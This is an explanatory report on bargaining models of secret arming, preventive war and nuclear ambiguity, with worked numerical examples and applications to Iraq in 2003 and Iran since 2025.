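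Suppose war costs each state 0.05 and the learning state's chance of winning is 0.5 on average, so that war is worth 0.45 to it. If the watching state is sure the learning state has learned nothing, it offers 0.45, and the learning state accepts. But this offer also gives the learning state the strongest incentive to learn. A state that is almost indifferent between accepting and fighting will find almost any news about its strength useful, whereas a state with a very good or very bad offer would probably make the same decision whatever it learned.

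How this leads to war depends on how much there is to learn. First suppose that the learning state's true chance of winning is within 0.075 of one half, with every value in that range equally likely. If it is offered 0.45 and learns its true chance, half the time it will find that war is worth more than the offer, by 0.0375 on average. Learning is therefore worth about 0.019. If it costs more than that, the state doesn't learn and there is peace.

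If learning costs less than about 0.008, the state always learns. The watching state expects this and raises its offer from 0.45 to 0.475, which only the strongest third of possible rivals would refuse. At costs between 0.008 and 0.019, the learning state has to randomise, because learning is worth its cost at the lower offer, which it would get if it never learned, but not at the higher offer, which it would get if it always learned.

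| Cost of learning | Probability that the state learns | Offer | Probability of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.008 | 100% | 0.475 | 33% |
| 0.012 | 94% | 0.465 | 38% |
| Just below 0.019 | 86% | 0.45 | 43% |
| Above 0.019 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

An ignorant state accepts any of these offers, so war happens only if the state has learned that it is strong. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that a higher cost of learning raises the risk of war until learning becomes too costly, at which point the risk disappears. A higher cost makes the state less likely to learn, which reduces the risk, but the watching state then makes lower offers because its rival is less likely to be informed, and the effect of the lower offers is always larger.

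If there is much more to learn, war is still most likely at moderate costs, but for a different reason. Suppose that the chance of winning could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Raising the offer slightly would now win over few informed rivals but give more to all the weak ones that would have accepted less. The best offer to an informed rival is therefore only 0.25, which only the weakest sixth accept. An uninformed rival refuses it, since war is worth 0.45 to it on average. Learning can prevent a war in this case, because a state may discover that it is so weak that accepting is better than fighting.

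When learning its own strength costs less than about 0.008, the state always learns it, and the chance of war is 83 per cent. At a slightly higher cost, the watching state still almost always offers 0.25, but the other state learns its strength only three-quarters of the time. The rest of the time it fights without knowing its strength, so the chance of war rises to about 88 per cent. As the cost rises further, the watching state offers 0.45 more often and the risk of war falls. Above a cost of 0.075, the state never learns its strength and there is no war.

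The increase from 83 to 88 per cent is small, and its size depends on the numbers used. The more robust point is that knowledge can either cause or prevent a war, depending on what offer a state would get without it. Under narrow conditions, greater initial uncertainty can even make war less likely, because it leads a state to investigate and learn that it should accept a poor offer. Gibilisco and colleagues show that this requires a lot of uncertainty, moderate learning costs, and a state learning mainly about its own cost of war. If the uncertainty is purely about who would win, more of it never makes war less likely.

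The model leaves out some ways states might escape the problem. Only one state can learn, and it cannot reveal what it knows. When there is little to learn, the other state makes a better offer to a rival it believes is informed. The learning state could therefore gain by publicising an exercise while keeping its results secret. Gibilisco and colleagues leave this possibility for later work.

### Hidden investment that does no harm

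Hidden investment need not make agreement harder. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. They showed that if it is uncertain who values the item more, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values it more. Akçay, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2016), in *Two-sided Unobservable Investment, Bargaining, and Efficiency*, ask what happens if both sides have chosen their valuations through investments that the other cannot see. Their example is two technology companies and a piece of software that one of them owns. Either company can spend money on connecting the software to its own products, but the money is wasted unless that company ends up with the software.

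If each valuation were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best workable rule would allow a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeded the seller's by at least 0.25. A buyer with a valuation of 0.2 could never buy, so no buyer would have spent money to reach that valuation, and valuations could not have been spread evenly from 0 to 1. Akçay and colleagues extend this argument to every pattern of investment under which even the best rule would block some worthwhile sales. They conclude that in equilibrium the item always goes to whoever values it more. This assumes that both sides expect to bargain under the best rule available, given correct beliefs about each other's investments.

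The outcome can still be inefficient. Suppose the seller can spend 0.5 to make the item worth 1 to itself, while the buyer can spend 0.8 to make it worth 1.6. The buyer would be the better owner, since it would gain 0.8 after costs and the seller only 0.5. But a seller that has already invested won't accept less than 1, and a buyer that has not yet invested won't pay more than 0.8. The seller therefore invests and keeps the item, the buyer doesn't invest, and neither can do better by changing only its own plan. If the buyer could commit in advance to pay a price between 0.5 and 0.8, the problem would be solved. The inefficiency comes from the lack of commitment, as it did for the watching state that could not promise a fair offer, and not from secrecy.

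The buyer's investment pays off only if there is a deal, so a buyer that expects negotiations to fail doesn't invest. Rational choice therefore removes the buyers with whom agreement would have been difficult. Hidden arms, by contrast, pay off only in a war, so rational states buy them only where some risk of war remains.

The seller's investment looks more like arming, because it benefits the seller when there is no sale. But it doesn't reduce what the buyer gets, whereas each state's arms change the payoffs of both, as Meirowitz and colleagues point out. A failed sale also leaves the item with the seller, so nothing is lost if the seller values it more than the buyer does, but a war destroys part of the prize whoever wins.

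## Preventive war against a programme that cannot be seen

In the examples so far, arms were ready to use by the time the states bargained. A nuclear programme takes years, and a rival that learns of it can attack before it produces a weapon. Debs and Monteiro's 2014 model represents this delay with two periods. In the first, the arming state decides whether to invest. The watching state, which may not notice the investment, then either offers a division of the prize or attacks. An attack destroys the investment. If there is no attack, the new capability is ready in the second period, when the watching state can see it and has to offer more.

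The model concerns deliberate military investment because economic growth seldom shifts power fast enough to frighten a rival into war. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Japan and Germany, whose economies grew quickly relative to America's in the 1980s. Neither decided to build a powerful military, and the United States never treated them as threats.

### Why a visible programme does not lead to war

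The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the article. In each period the two states again divide a prize worth 1. War is worth 0.5 to the watching state and 0.3 to the arming state, rising to 0.6 for the arming state once its new weapons work. Investing costs 0.05. Both states value a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now (a discount factor of 0.9).

Suppose the watching state can see everything. If it tolerates the programme, it keeps 0.7 now and 0.4 in the next period, which is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.06. If it attacks, it gets 0.5 now and 0.7 later, which is worth 1.13, so it would attack. The arming state expects this and doesn't invest. The watching state therefore keeps 0.7 in both periods, worth 1.33, and there is no war.

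In the usual account of preventive war, a rising state's inability to promise restraint is enough to provoke an attack. In *What Caused the Iraq War*, an exchange about their article, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argued that when power comes from military investment, this inability leads to war only if the investment may also go unnoticed. Their argument depends on a delay between investing in arms and being able to use them. In Jackson and Morelli's model, countries go to war even though each can see the other's arms, but those arms are usable at once, so neither side can strike before the other's are ready.

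### When detection is uncertain

Hidden investment leads to war in the two-period model only if three conditions hold together:

- The new capability is worth more than it costs. Here it adds 0.3 in the next period, worth 0.27 today, and costs 0.05.
- The power shift would hurt the watching state more than a war would. War wastes 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the shift would cost the watching state 0.27.
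- Investment is still worthwhile after allowing for discovery. If the detection probability is *s*, the expected gain is (1 − *s*) × 0.27. This exceeds 0.05 as long as *s* is below about 0.815.

If the capability isn't worth what it costs, the arming state doesn't invest. If war would hurt the watching state more than the shift in power would, the arming state invests, and the watching state accepts this and concedes more later. If detection is good enough, the threat of attack deters investment as it does with a visible programme.

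When all three conditions hold, both states randomise. Call the gain from arming *G*, the total cost of war *C* and the cost of investing *K*, which here are 0.27, 0.2 and 0.05. Debs and Monteiro show that the arming state invests with probability

*q* = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *G*/*C*)

and that a watching state that has seen no sign of a programme refrains from attacking with probability

*r* = *K* / ((1 − *s*) × *G*).

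Both formulas follow from the requirement that neither state can gain by favouring one action. If the watching state detects nothing and attacks, it gets 1.13. If it holds back, it gets 1.33 against a rival that hasn't armed and 1.06 against one that has. Attacking and holding back are equally good when the chance that the rival has armed is 0.2/0.27, or 74 per cent. When half of all programmes are detected, detecting nothing lowers the watching state's estimate of that chance, so the rival has to arm 85 per cent of the time to keep the estimate at 74 per cent.

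The arming state spends 0.05 and gains 0.27 if it escapes attack, so it must escape 18.5 per cent of the time to break even. Since the watching state discovers half of all programmes and always attacks those, it must hold back 37 per cent of the time when it has seen nothing. War occurs 79 per cent of the time, and 12 per cent of wars are against a state that had not armed.

| Detection probability | Arming state invests | Watching state holds back after seeing nothing | War | Share of wars against a state that had not armed |
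| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 74% | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 23% | 80% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 37% | 79% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 93% | 77% | under 1% |
| Above 0.815 | 0 | 100% | 0 | no wars |

Until detection reaches the threshold, improving it makes war only slightly less likely but makes mistaken wars much rarer. Less wasteful war would make mistakes more common, because the watching state would attack on weaker suspicion. If war wasted 0.1 instead of 0.2, the share of mistaken wars at a detection probability of 0.5 would rise from 12 to 40 per cent.

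A more expensive programme makes war less likely in this model. If investing cost 0.1, the chance of war at a detection probability of 0.5 would fall from 79 to 57 per cent. A higher cost had the opposite effect in the earlier example of secret arming, because hidden arms were useful only in a war. Here they are useful only if the watching state doesn't attack before they are ready, so a state will invest at a higher cost only if peace is more likely. Whether sanctions on a weapons programme calm a crisis may therefore depend on whether the weapons would be ready in time for it.

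### Why war stops so suddenly

When the probability of detection is just below 0.815, the arming state invests 94 per cent of the time and war happens 77 per cent of the time, but just above 0.815 there is no arming and no war. In the model, arming can't become gradually rarer as detection improves.

Suppose the detection probability is 0.8 and the arming state invests only 10 per cent of the time. The watching state would then be reassured when it found nothing, and would attack only after discovering a programme. Investing would give the arming state a one-in-five chance of a gain worth 0.27, or 0.054 on average, at a cost of 0.05, so it would do better to invest every time. Only the danger of an attack without warning can deter it, and the watching state is willing to attack without warning only if its suspicion is as high as 74 per cent. The better the detection, the more often the arming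 state has to invest for suspicion to stay that high after the watching state finds nothing. Above a detection probability of 0.815, the risk of discovery is enough to make investment unprofitable, so the watching state no longer needs to attack when it has seen nothing.

Taken literally, this implies that a small improvement in intelligence could end the danger of war if detection is already near the threshold, and would achieve little otherwise. Governments don't know where the threshold is. The sharp jump also depends on assuming that warnings are never false. Jelnov and colleagues (2017) use an otherwise similar model in which intelligence can miss a real programme or report one that doesn't exist.

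When warnings can be false, good intelligence still makes war much less likely but no longer eliminates it. Suppose the detection probability is 0.9, well above the threshold, but a state that hasn't armed still triggers a warning 5 per cent of the time. If the arming state never invested, the watching state would know that every warning was false and ignore it, which would make investing safe. So in equilibrium the arming state invests 14 per cent of the time and the watching state attacks after about nine warnings in ten. War happens 15 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of these wars are against a state that hasn't armed.

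A falsely accused government could try to prove its innocence by opening its facilities. Jelnov and colleagues point out that full inspection is a much greater burden for some nations than for others, and the accusing state may not know how great the burden is for the nation it suspects. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a bomb than it seems.

### Longer rivalries and the limits of concessions

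Most rivalries last longer than two periods. Debs and Monteiro also analyse a version of their model without a fixed end, in which an attack destroys the current programme and prevents another for a set number of periods. They call this number the effectiveness of preventive war. New weapons last for ever once they are ready.

With the same numbers and a detection probability of 0.5, the arming state invests in 11 per cent of the periods in which it can if an attack prevents a new programme for one period, and in 4 per cent if an attack prevents one for five. The share of wars that are mistaken rises from 88 to 96 per cent. An attack that prevents a programme for longer is worth making on weaker suspicion, so a lower rate of investment is enough to provoke one. But the watching state's chance of attacking after seeing nothing stays the same, because it depends on what makes arming worthwhile,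 so a larger share of its attacks hit a state that has not invested.

These percentages are far higher than in the two-period game because the weapons now bring an extra 0.3 in every later period, worth 2.7 in total. With that much to lose, a suspicion of 6 per cent is enough to justify attack. Because a programme costing 0.05 gives a permanent advantage, the states in the model also fight in about 96 per cent of the periods in which arming is possible, which no real pair of states does. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. More effective attack makes mistaken wars a larger share of all wars and makes war possible in more circumstances, although it slightly lowers the chance of war where war was already possible.

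A longer rivalry also lets the watching state reward the arming state for staying unarmed. This is impossible in the two-period game, because the arming state has already decided whether to invest when it receives an offer, and the rivalry ends before a later offer could reward it. If the rivalry has no fixed end, the watching state can offer more than 0.3 in every period as long as it sees no sign of a programme.

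If the detection probability is 0.8, an offer of 0.35 is just enough to deter secret investment. The arming state gets a total worth 3.5 by accepting the offer for ever. If it secretly invested, it would have an 80 per cent chance of being discovered and attacked, after which it would get 0.3 per period, and a 20 per cent chance of reaching 0.6. After the cost of investing, this option is also worth 3.5.

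The watching state prefers to make concessions if an attack would prevent a new programme for up to three periods, but does better to stop making them and attack if the effect would last four or more. Concessions are therefore least likely to keep the peace when the watching state is best at destroying programmes. Patience does not necessarily make peace more likely either, because a patient arming state cares more about the permanent gain from new weapons and asks for larger concessions in return for giving it up.

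### Programmes that advance by chance

Real programmes advance in steps, and governments get repeated reports about them. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (*International Organization*, 2016), Bas and Coe model a state that can work towards nuclear weapons over time while its rival imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. Without a deal, the rival waits and attacks when it thinks a weapon is imminent. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the rival finds out, which is enough to produce weapons that take the rival by surprise, crises over suspected progress and possibly mistaken wars.

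In Debs and Monteiro's model, uncertainty comes mainly from the arming state's unpredictable decision to invest. In Bas and Coe's, a rival that was sure the state had decided to invest would still not know how far the programme had got. Their model seems closer to most nuclear disputes, which are usually about how many months or years remain before the state has a weapon.

Bas and Coe also conclude that better monitoring can encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. An example, which is not theirs, shows how this could happen. Suppose a programme has a 20 per cent chance each year of moving from an early stage to a late one. Starting the year after it reaches the late stage, it has a 25 per cent chance each year of producing a weapon, which everyone sees. The watching state has some chance each year of discovering a late-stage programme, and attacks if it does. It also attacks if it has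 seen nothing but believes there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the programme is at the late stage.

If a state has a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering a rival's hidden programme, its suspicion that one exists rises from 15 per cent after one year to 22 per cent after two and 27 per cent after three, at which point it attacks. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, its suspicion never rises above 19 per cent, and it can wait.

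| | 30% chance of discovery a year | 50% chance of discovery a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack after discovery | 22% | 80% |
| Attack on suspicion alone | 70% | 0 |
| Arming state gets the weapon | 8% | 20% |

Better monitoring prevents attacks on suspicion alone, almost three-quarters of which would have hit a programme still at the early stage. But it also raises the arming state's chance of success from 8 to 20 per cent, which makes starting a programme more attractive. Debs and Monteiro's two-period model does not capture this effect, because the watching state has only one chance to attack and so better monitoring can't lead it to wait.

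Bas and Coe find that, historically, a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of it explain the character and outcome of most encounters between a state seeking nuclear weapons and a potential attacker. This finding contradicts earlier studies and supports their model over a static one. But intelligence estimates are hard to use as evidence, because a government that wants a war may get, or ask for, estimates that support it. In that case, the estimates do not explain the war.

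In a later article, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces them, whereas early deals rely on the threat of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep building. This complicates the steady concessions in Debs and Monteiro's model, which never need to grow because the programme has no stages.

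### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, largely on the grounds that Saddam Hussein was seeking weapons of mass destruction. He had no nuclear programme, so in Debs and Monteiro's terms the watching state attacked a state that had not armed.

Debs and Monteiro argue that two changes had made such a war more likely. After the Cold War, the United States could attack a non-nuclear state without fearing a clash with another great power, so preventive war became less risky. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then reduced American confidence in discovering dangerous programmes in time, and made the consequences of missing one look worse. Iraq was a likelier target than North Korea or Iran because those two could have done more damage in retaliation. Debs and Monteiro also argue that the conditions that made war attractive made it more likely to be mistaken.

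They don't claim that their theory predicted this particular war, and the theory fits it only loosely. In their example, a fall in the probability of detection from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the chance of war by only about four percentage points. The loss of confidence after 2001 could have mattered much only if it pushed the United States across the threshold, and there is no independent measure of where that threshold was. Attacks on unarmed states are also a minority of wars in the two-period example. They make up most wars in the longer game, but only because almost any suspicion justifies an attack there.

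The political scientist David Lake replied that there was no uncertainty to explain. Nearly everyone in the Bush administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing such weapons, he wrote, and this mistaken belief was what mattered. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were uncertain, unable to rule out a programme or to be sure of catching a future one before it succeeded. They accept that the administration demanded exceptionally strong evidence that Iraq had no weapons, but point out that support for the war extended far beyond the administration.

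In Debs and Monteiro's model, the watching state becomes certain only after a warning, and warnings are never false. In 2003 the Bush administration had evidence that it found persuasive, and the evidence was wrong. The version of the model with false alarms therefore describes 2003 better than the original. It doesn't require officials to have been in doubt about each report, but it does require them to have judged without bias how often such reports are false, which Lake denies they did.

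Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, argued that private information was not an important obstacle to a settlement, because leaders in both Washington and Baghdad had deluded themselves. He also criticised bargaining theory for ignoring domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after victory. In the example, a modest mistake about that cost would change the result. If war were actually worth 0.4 to the watching state, and not 0.5, it would waste 0.3, more than the 0.27 at stake, and the state would do better to tolerate a rival that was certain to arm.

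Debs and Monteiro reply that misperceptions were not necessary for the war and so did not really cause it. This doesn't follow. Their model shows that a rational government could have fought in these circumstances, but the government that did fight may have had other reasons.

Other critics question whether the model fits the events. Spaniel objects that imperfect information can't explain the war, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before it began. Lake argues that Saddam had earlier left his rivals in doubt for so long because he was also addressing other audiences. An article in the Washington Monthly asks why a limited strike on Iraqi facilities would have been too costly when a long occupation was not. The model can't explain this because it includes only one kind of attack.

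Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on hidden weapons. He argues that peace can be so expensive that war leaves both sides better off on average, and that the costs of arming had made it so in this case. The war is therefore weak evidence for any one theory, though it shows how a government can convince itself to attack when its rival cannot prove that it has no programme.

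### Iran since 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. According to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*, they struck again in February 2026, starting a war that was still going on in November, and both times their stated aim was to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. Iran denies seeking one. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the first campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's uranium-enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran has declared but never let inspectors visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, Iran refuses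 to resume normal inspections while it is under American military threat. Debs and Monteiro assume that an attack leaves the detection probability unchanged. In Iran it seems to have fallen, and in their model worse detection makes a later war more likely to be mistaken. The second strikes came only eight months after the first, which suggests that the attackers did not think they had delayed Iran's programme for long.

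## When a state gains by leaving its arsenal in doubt

Doubt about a state's arsenal can protect it directly, because a government that isn't sure whether its rival is armed may decide not to attack. In the models of secret arming, by contrast, a rival's ignorance helps the arming state only if there is a war or if the state needs time to finish its weapons.

Strategic ambiguity is a deliberate policy of leaving a rival unsure what weapons a state has. The state wants its rival to suspect that it may be hiding something, whereas ordinary secrecy works best when the rival suspects nothing, and a lie works only if the rival believes it. Refusing weapons inspectors is an obvious way to create this suspicion, since the rival can see the refusal but not the arsenal.

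### Doves, opportunists and hawks

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, ask whether the world is safer when states cannot leave their arsenals in doubt. In their model, a small power without advanced weapons can pay to develop them. It then either admits inspectors, who never make mistakes, or refuses them. A big power decides whether to attack.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the article, but the symbols do:

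- An attack costs the arming state α = 1. If it has the weapons, it recovers γ = 0.95 of this by using them in its defence.
- Investment costs 0.228 and succeeds with probability σ = 0.5. The article measures the cost by κ, which is the cost divided by σγ, here 0.48.
- Attacking an armed state costs the watching state an extra *c* = 0.5.
- Leaving an armed state alone costs the watching state *d* = 0.1 if that state is ordinary. With probability τ = 0.1 it is a dangerous type that might share its weapons with terrorists, and then *d* = 1.
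- The watching state's gain from attacking, before these costs, is *a*. It is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and only the watching state knows it.

If the watching state sees weapons and knows nothing else about their owner, it loses an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 by leaving the owner alone. Attacking is then worthwhile only if *a* is above 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31. Half of all possible watching states are doves, which have a negative *a* and would not attack an unarmed state. Another 34.5 per cent are hawks, which have an *a* above 0.31 and attack whether or not the other state is armed. The remaining 15.5 per cent are opportunists, which attack a state they know to be unarmed but not an armed one.

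A small power might not want to prove that it is harmless, because other states may be opportunists. If inspections show that it has no weapons, the watching state cannot commit to not taking advantage.

### Fewer weapons and more attacks

Suppose first that the arsenal is always visible. Opportunists and hawks attack an unarmed state half the time, and it loses 1 when attacked. Only hawks attack an armed state, which then loses 0.05. Weapons are therefore worth about 0.48 to an ordinary state. Investing gives it a one-in-two chance of getting them, which is worth 0.241. This exceeds the investment's price of 0.228, so the state always invests.

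If the state never reveals its arsenal, its weapons can reduce the harm from an attack but cannot deter one. With a 48 per cent chance of attack, the investment is worth 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.228, exactly its cost. Ordinary states therefore randomise, as in the worked example of secret arming. They invest 36 per cent of the time, which keeps the chance of attack at 48 per cent. The dangerous type values the weapons more, so it always invests.

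| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that an ordinary state invests | 100% | 36% |
| Probability that the arming state is armed | 50% | 21% |
| Probability of attack | 42% | 48% |
| Average loss of an ordinary arming state | 0.487 | 0.480 |

Ambiguity makes an attack more likely, yet both sides prefer it. The arming state saves most of the money it would have spent on weapons, which slightly outweighs the extra danger. Doves and hawks on the other side would act the same way whether or not their rival is armed, and they prefer to face fewer weapons. Opportunists lose useful information, but even the opportunist that values it most (*a* = 0.04) loses less on average under ambiguity (0.066) than under disclosure (0.075). The one possible exception is the dangerous arming state, which prefers ambiguity only if keeping its weapons in peacetime is worth less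 than about 0.1 to it.

Deterrence is weak in this example. Only opportunists with *a* below 0.04, who make up 2 per cent of possible watching states, hold back because of the doubt. The other opportunists attack, and sometimes hit an armed state that they would have left alone had they known it was armed. Most of the benefit comes from building fewer weapons.

The range of investment costs in which every watching state gains from ambiguity is also narrow, from 0.225 to 0.231. Below it, states would arm so often under ambiguity that some opportunists would prefer disclosure. Above it, an ordinary state would not arm even if its arsenal were open to view, so inspections would do no harm. The range is wider when more watching states have only a little to gain from attacking, because doubt deters these states. Baliga and Sjöström claim only that such cases exist, which is enough to refute the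 view that inspections must always reduce proliferation.

### Why an armed state stays silent

An unarmed state has an obvious reason to refuse inspectors, but an armed state's reason is less clear, since proof of its weapons would deter opportunists. Yet if armed states always gave proof, a refusal would reveal that a state was unarmed, and no ambiguity would remain.

In the ambiguous equilibrium, an armed state stays silent because its rival might infer from a display of weapons that it is dangerous. Inspectors can count its weapons but cannot establish whether it is dangerous. If the rival took a display as proof that it faced the dangerous type, it would attack whenever *a* was above −0.5. The chance of attack would then rise from 48 to 75 per cent, because even many doves would rather fight than let a reckless government keep the bomb.

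The watching state need not be certain that a state showing its weapons is dangerous for silence to be the better choice. A likelihood of at least 40 per cent is enough. Even that may seem high, since ordinary states sometimes arm too, and in the example 24 per cent of armed states are dangerous. But Baliga and Sjöström give a reason to suspect a state that shows its weapons. The dangerous type values its weapons in peacetime as well as in war, so it has more to gain from any step that might prevent an attack.

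A North Korean vice foreign minister told visiting American scientists that a report that North Korea already had nuclear weapons might cause the United States to act against the country. Israel's refusal to say whether it has nuclear weapons may have a similar purpose, to deter its neighbours without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

With the same numbers, there is also an equilibrium in which every armed state shows its weapons instead of staying silent. A rival then learns nothing about a state's character from seeing its weapons, and the chance of attack on an armed state is only 34.5 per cent. Which equilibrium states end up in depends on what they expect of each other, and the model cannot predict that. If a dangerous state's weapons did a rival less harm than the rival would suffer by attacking an armed state (*d* below *c*), revealing weapons would always make attack less likely,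 and only the open equilibrium would remain.

The model also leaves out prestige, which a secret weapon cannot bring. A government that wanted recognition as a nuclear power would have a strong reason to reveal its weapons.

### Inspections on demand

In a third equilibrium, the watching state sends either a tough or a conciliatory message before the other state decides whether to invest. Neither message directly affects the sender's payoff. After a tough message, which Baliga and Sjöström interpret as a demand for inspections, the arming state always invests and shows its weapons if it gets any. After a conciliatory message, it invests less and shows nothing.

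In the example, this equilibrium exists only if weapons are slightly cheaper. If investing costs 0.214, opportunists with *a* between about 0.03 and 0.16 send the tough message, because they value information more than a lower risk of proliferation. They make up about 6 per cent of watching states, and all the others send the conciliatory message. The arming state has weapons 35 per cent of the time after the conciliatory message and 50 per cent of the time after the tough one.

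Hawks also send the conciliatory message, because they would rather attack a state that has not armed. A small power that receives it therefore knows that the sender may already have decided to attack, and an attack follows 45 per cent of the time. If hawks were much more common, the message would not persuade the small power to hold back from arming, and this equilibrium would not exist. Baliga and Sjöström think that hawks are rare when the weapons are nuclear, since few governments would attack a nuclear-armed state without strong evidence that it was about to share its weapons with terrorists.

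### If the arsenals already exist

The idea that doubt can prevent war predates this model. Sobel (1992), in *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies*, considers two countries whose stocks of weapons are already fixed. An attack succeeds if the attacker has more weapons, and a failed attack leaves the attacker much worse off, so a country that doesn't know its rival's stock may decide not to attack.

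Suppose each country has between one and five missiles and can prove how many. A country with five has reason to prove it, because doing so discourages attack. A country that stays silent must then have four or fewer, so a country with four has reason to disclose too, and so on down. Once both stocks are known, a country with more missiles can attack and be certain of winning. If all five numbers are equally likely, the stocks differ four times in five. Sobel concludes that, before either country knows its own strength, both expect to do worse than if disclosure had been impossible.

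Doubt about a state's arsenal has opposite effects on attacks in the two models. In Sobel's, doubt prevents attacks but cannot last once countries can prove their strength. In the example from Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt lasts because proof of strength also looks like evidence of bad character. Attacks become slightly more common, and the gain comes from building fewer weapons. The case for tolerating ambiguity therefore depends on whether the weapons already exist, because an inspection that reveals an old arsenal cannot change the decision to build it.

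### How often doubt helps

By 2012, 190 countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members promise to accept inspections. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, ask why so many would give up the advantages of leaving rivals in doubt. They compare two versions of a model, one in which the watching state can see whether its rival has armed and one in which it cannot. The rival is either ordinary or "motivated", meaning that it values nuclear weapons for their own sake and that the watching state feels threatened if it gets them.

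An example constructed for this report shows when doubt helps an armed state. Suppose that a quarter of states are motivated, and that the watching state loses 0.5 if it leaves a motivated state with weapons alone. If it attacks, it loses 0.4 when the target is armed and 0.1 when it is not. Without inspections, only motivated states arm. The watching state then loses an average of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 by leaving a state alone and 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175 by attacking, so it does not attack, and the motivated states keep their weapons.

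Inspections would let the watching state attack only states that had armed. It would lose 0.5 by tolerating a motivated state and 0.4 by attacking one, so war becomes possible. The outcome depends on what a war is worth to the arming state. If weapons cost 0.2 and fighting with them is worth 0.5, about 8 per cent of ordinary states also arm, the watching state attacks 40 per cent of armed states, and the overall chance of war is 12.5 per cent.

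Ambiguity prevents all of these wars, but it benefits only the motivated state, which has the weapon. The watching state and the ordinary states do as well on average with ambiguity as without it.

The example also assumes that an ordinary state would be better off attacked while armed than at peace, even after paying for its weapons, which few governments could believe. An ordinary state that is visibly unarmed is safe in this model, so it would not arm otherwise. Without this assumption, the threat of attack deters every state from arming in the version with inspections, and there is no war. Benson and Wen describe the conditions under which doubt deters successfully as restrictive. In most of the other cases they examine, inspections lead to no more war than ambiguity, and often to less.

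A case that covers most of the possible values in a model may not cover most of history, though, because nobody knows how often each set of values occurs. The more important difference between the two theories is whether the watching state would attack a rival that it knew to be unarmed. Benson and Wen assume that it would gain nothing by attacking, so a state that proves its innocence is safe. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, half of all watching states would attack. Benson and Wen's assumption probably fits most members of the treaty, because they have no powerful neighbour waiting for proof of their weakness, but a country with such a neighbour has more to fear from inspectors.

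A state might also leave its arsenal in doubt to get paid for disarming. In an earlier version without inspections, Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, found that the watching state never pays for disarmament if it can predict exactly who will arm. As with secret arming, a state sure of a concession would not build the weapons, so payments occur only when it is uncertain whether there is a weapon to give up.

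The later comparison of ambiguity with inspections weakens the case for using doubt to extort payment. A state that might be paid under ambiguity is certain to be paid under inspections, because the watching state can see what it is paying for. Some states still prefer ambiguity, either because it saves them the cost of building weapons or because the weapons would be worth more to them in a war than the payment.

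### Saddam Hussein's refusal

Hamdani, an Iraqi general who commanded Republican Guard troops, called Saddam Hussein's policy "deterrence by doubt." Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s and none by the end of the decade. When Saddam told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, someone suggested that the government remove all doubt. According to a study of captured records that Baliga and Sjöström cite, Saddam flatly refused because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. Top military leaders learned only months before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no such weapons.

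Saddam Hussein's refusal to remove doubt is good evidence of strategic ambiguity, but his refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's "weaknesses and vulnerabilities" than about the American response. Inspectors looking for chemical weapons would also have learned the location and condition of his ordinary forces. A government that did not want to suggest it had forbidden weapons might keep inspectors out just to protect that information, creating ambiguity only as a side effect.

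Neither motive explains why Saddam accepted the risk of war with the United States, whose army had easily beaten his in 1991. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, argues that he expected to be bombed, not invaded. In December 1998, after Iraq turned inspectors away, American aircraft and missiles struck Iraqi weapons sites for four days. Saddam told Piro that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike. In a recorded conversation, one of his advisers predicted that the Americans would again use air power rather than send troops, because of their experience in Somalia.

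Schram calls the use of limited force to hold back a growing rival "hassling", and he shows how being good at it can make war more likely. In his model, a rising state decides how much to invest in future strength. The other state can go to war at once or hassle, and only it knows exactly how good it is at hassling. In one numerical case, it is good at hassling with probability 0.8. A good hassler would go to war only if the investment added more than 0.675 to the rising state's chance of victory, and a poor one if it added more than 0.625. The rising state invests 0.625 and avoids war, because the small gain from investing 0.675 isn't worth the risk of war with a poor hassler.

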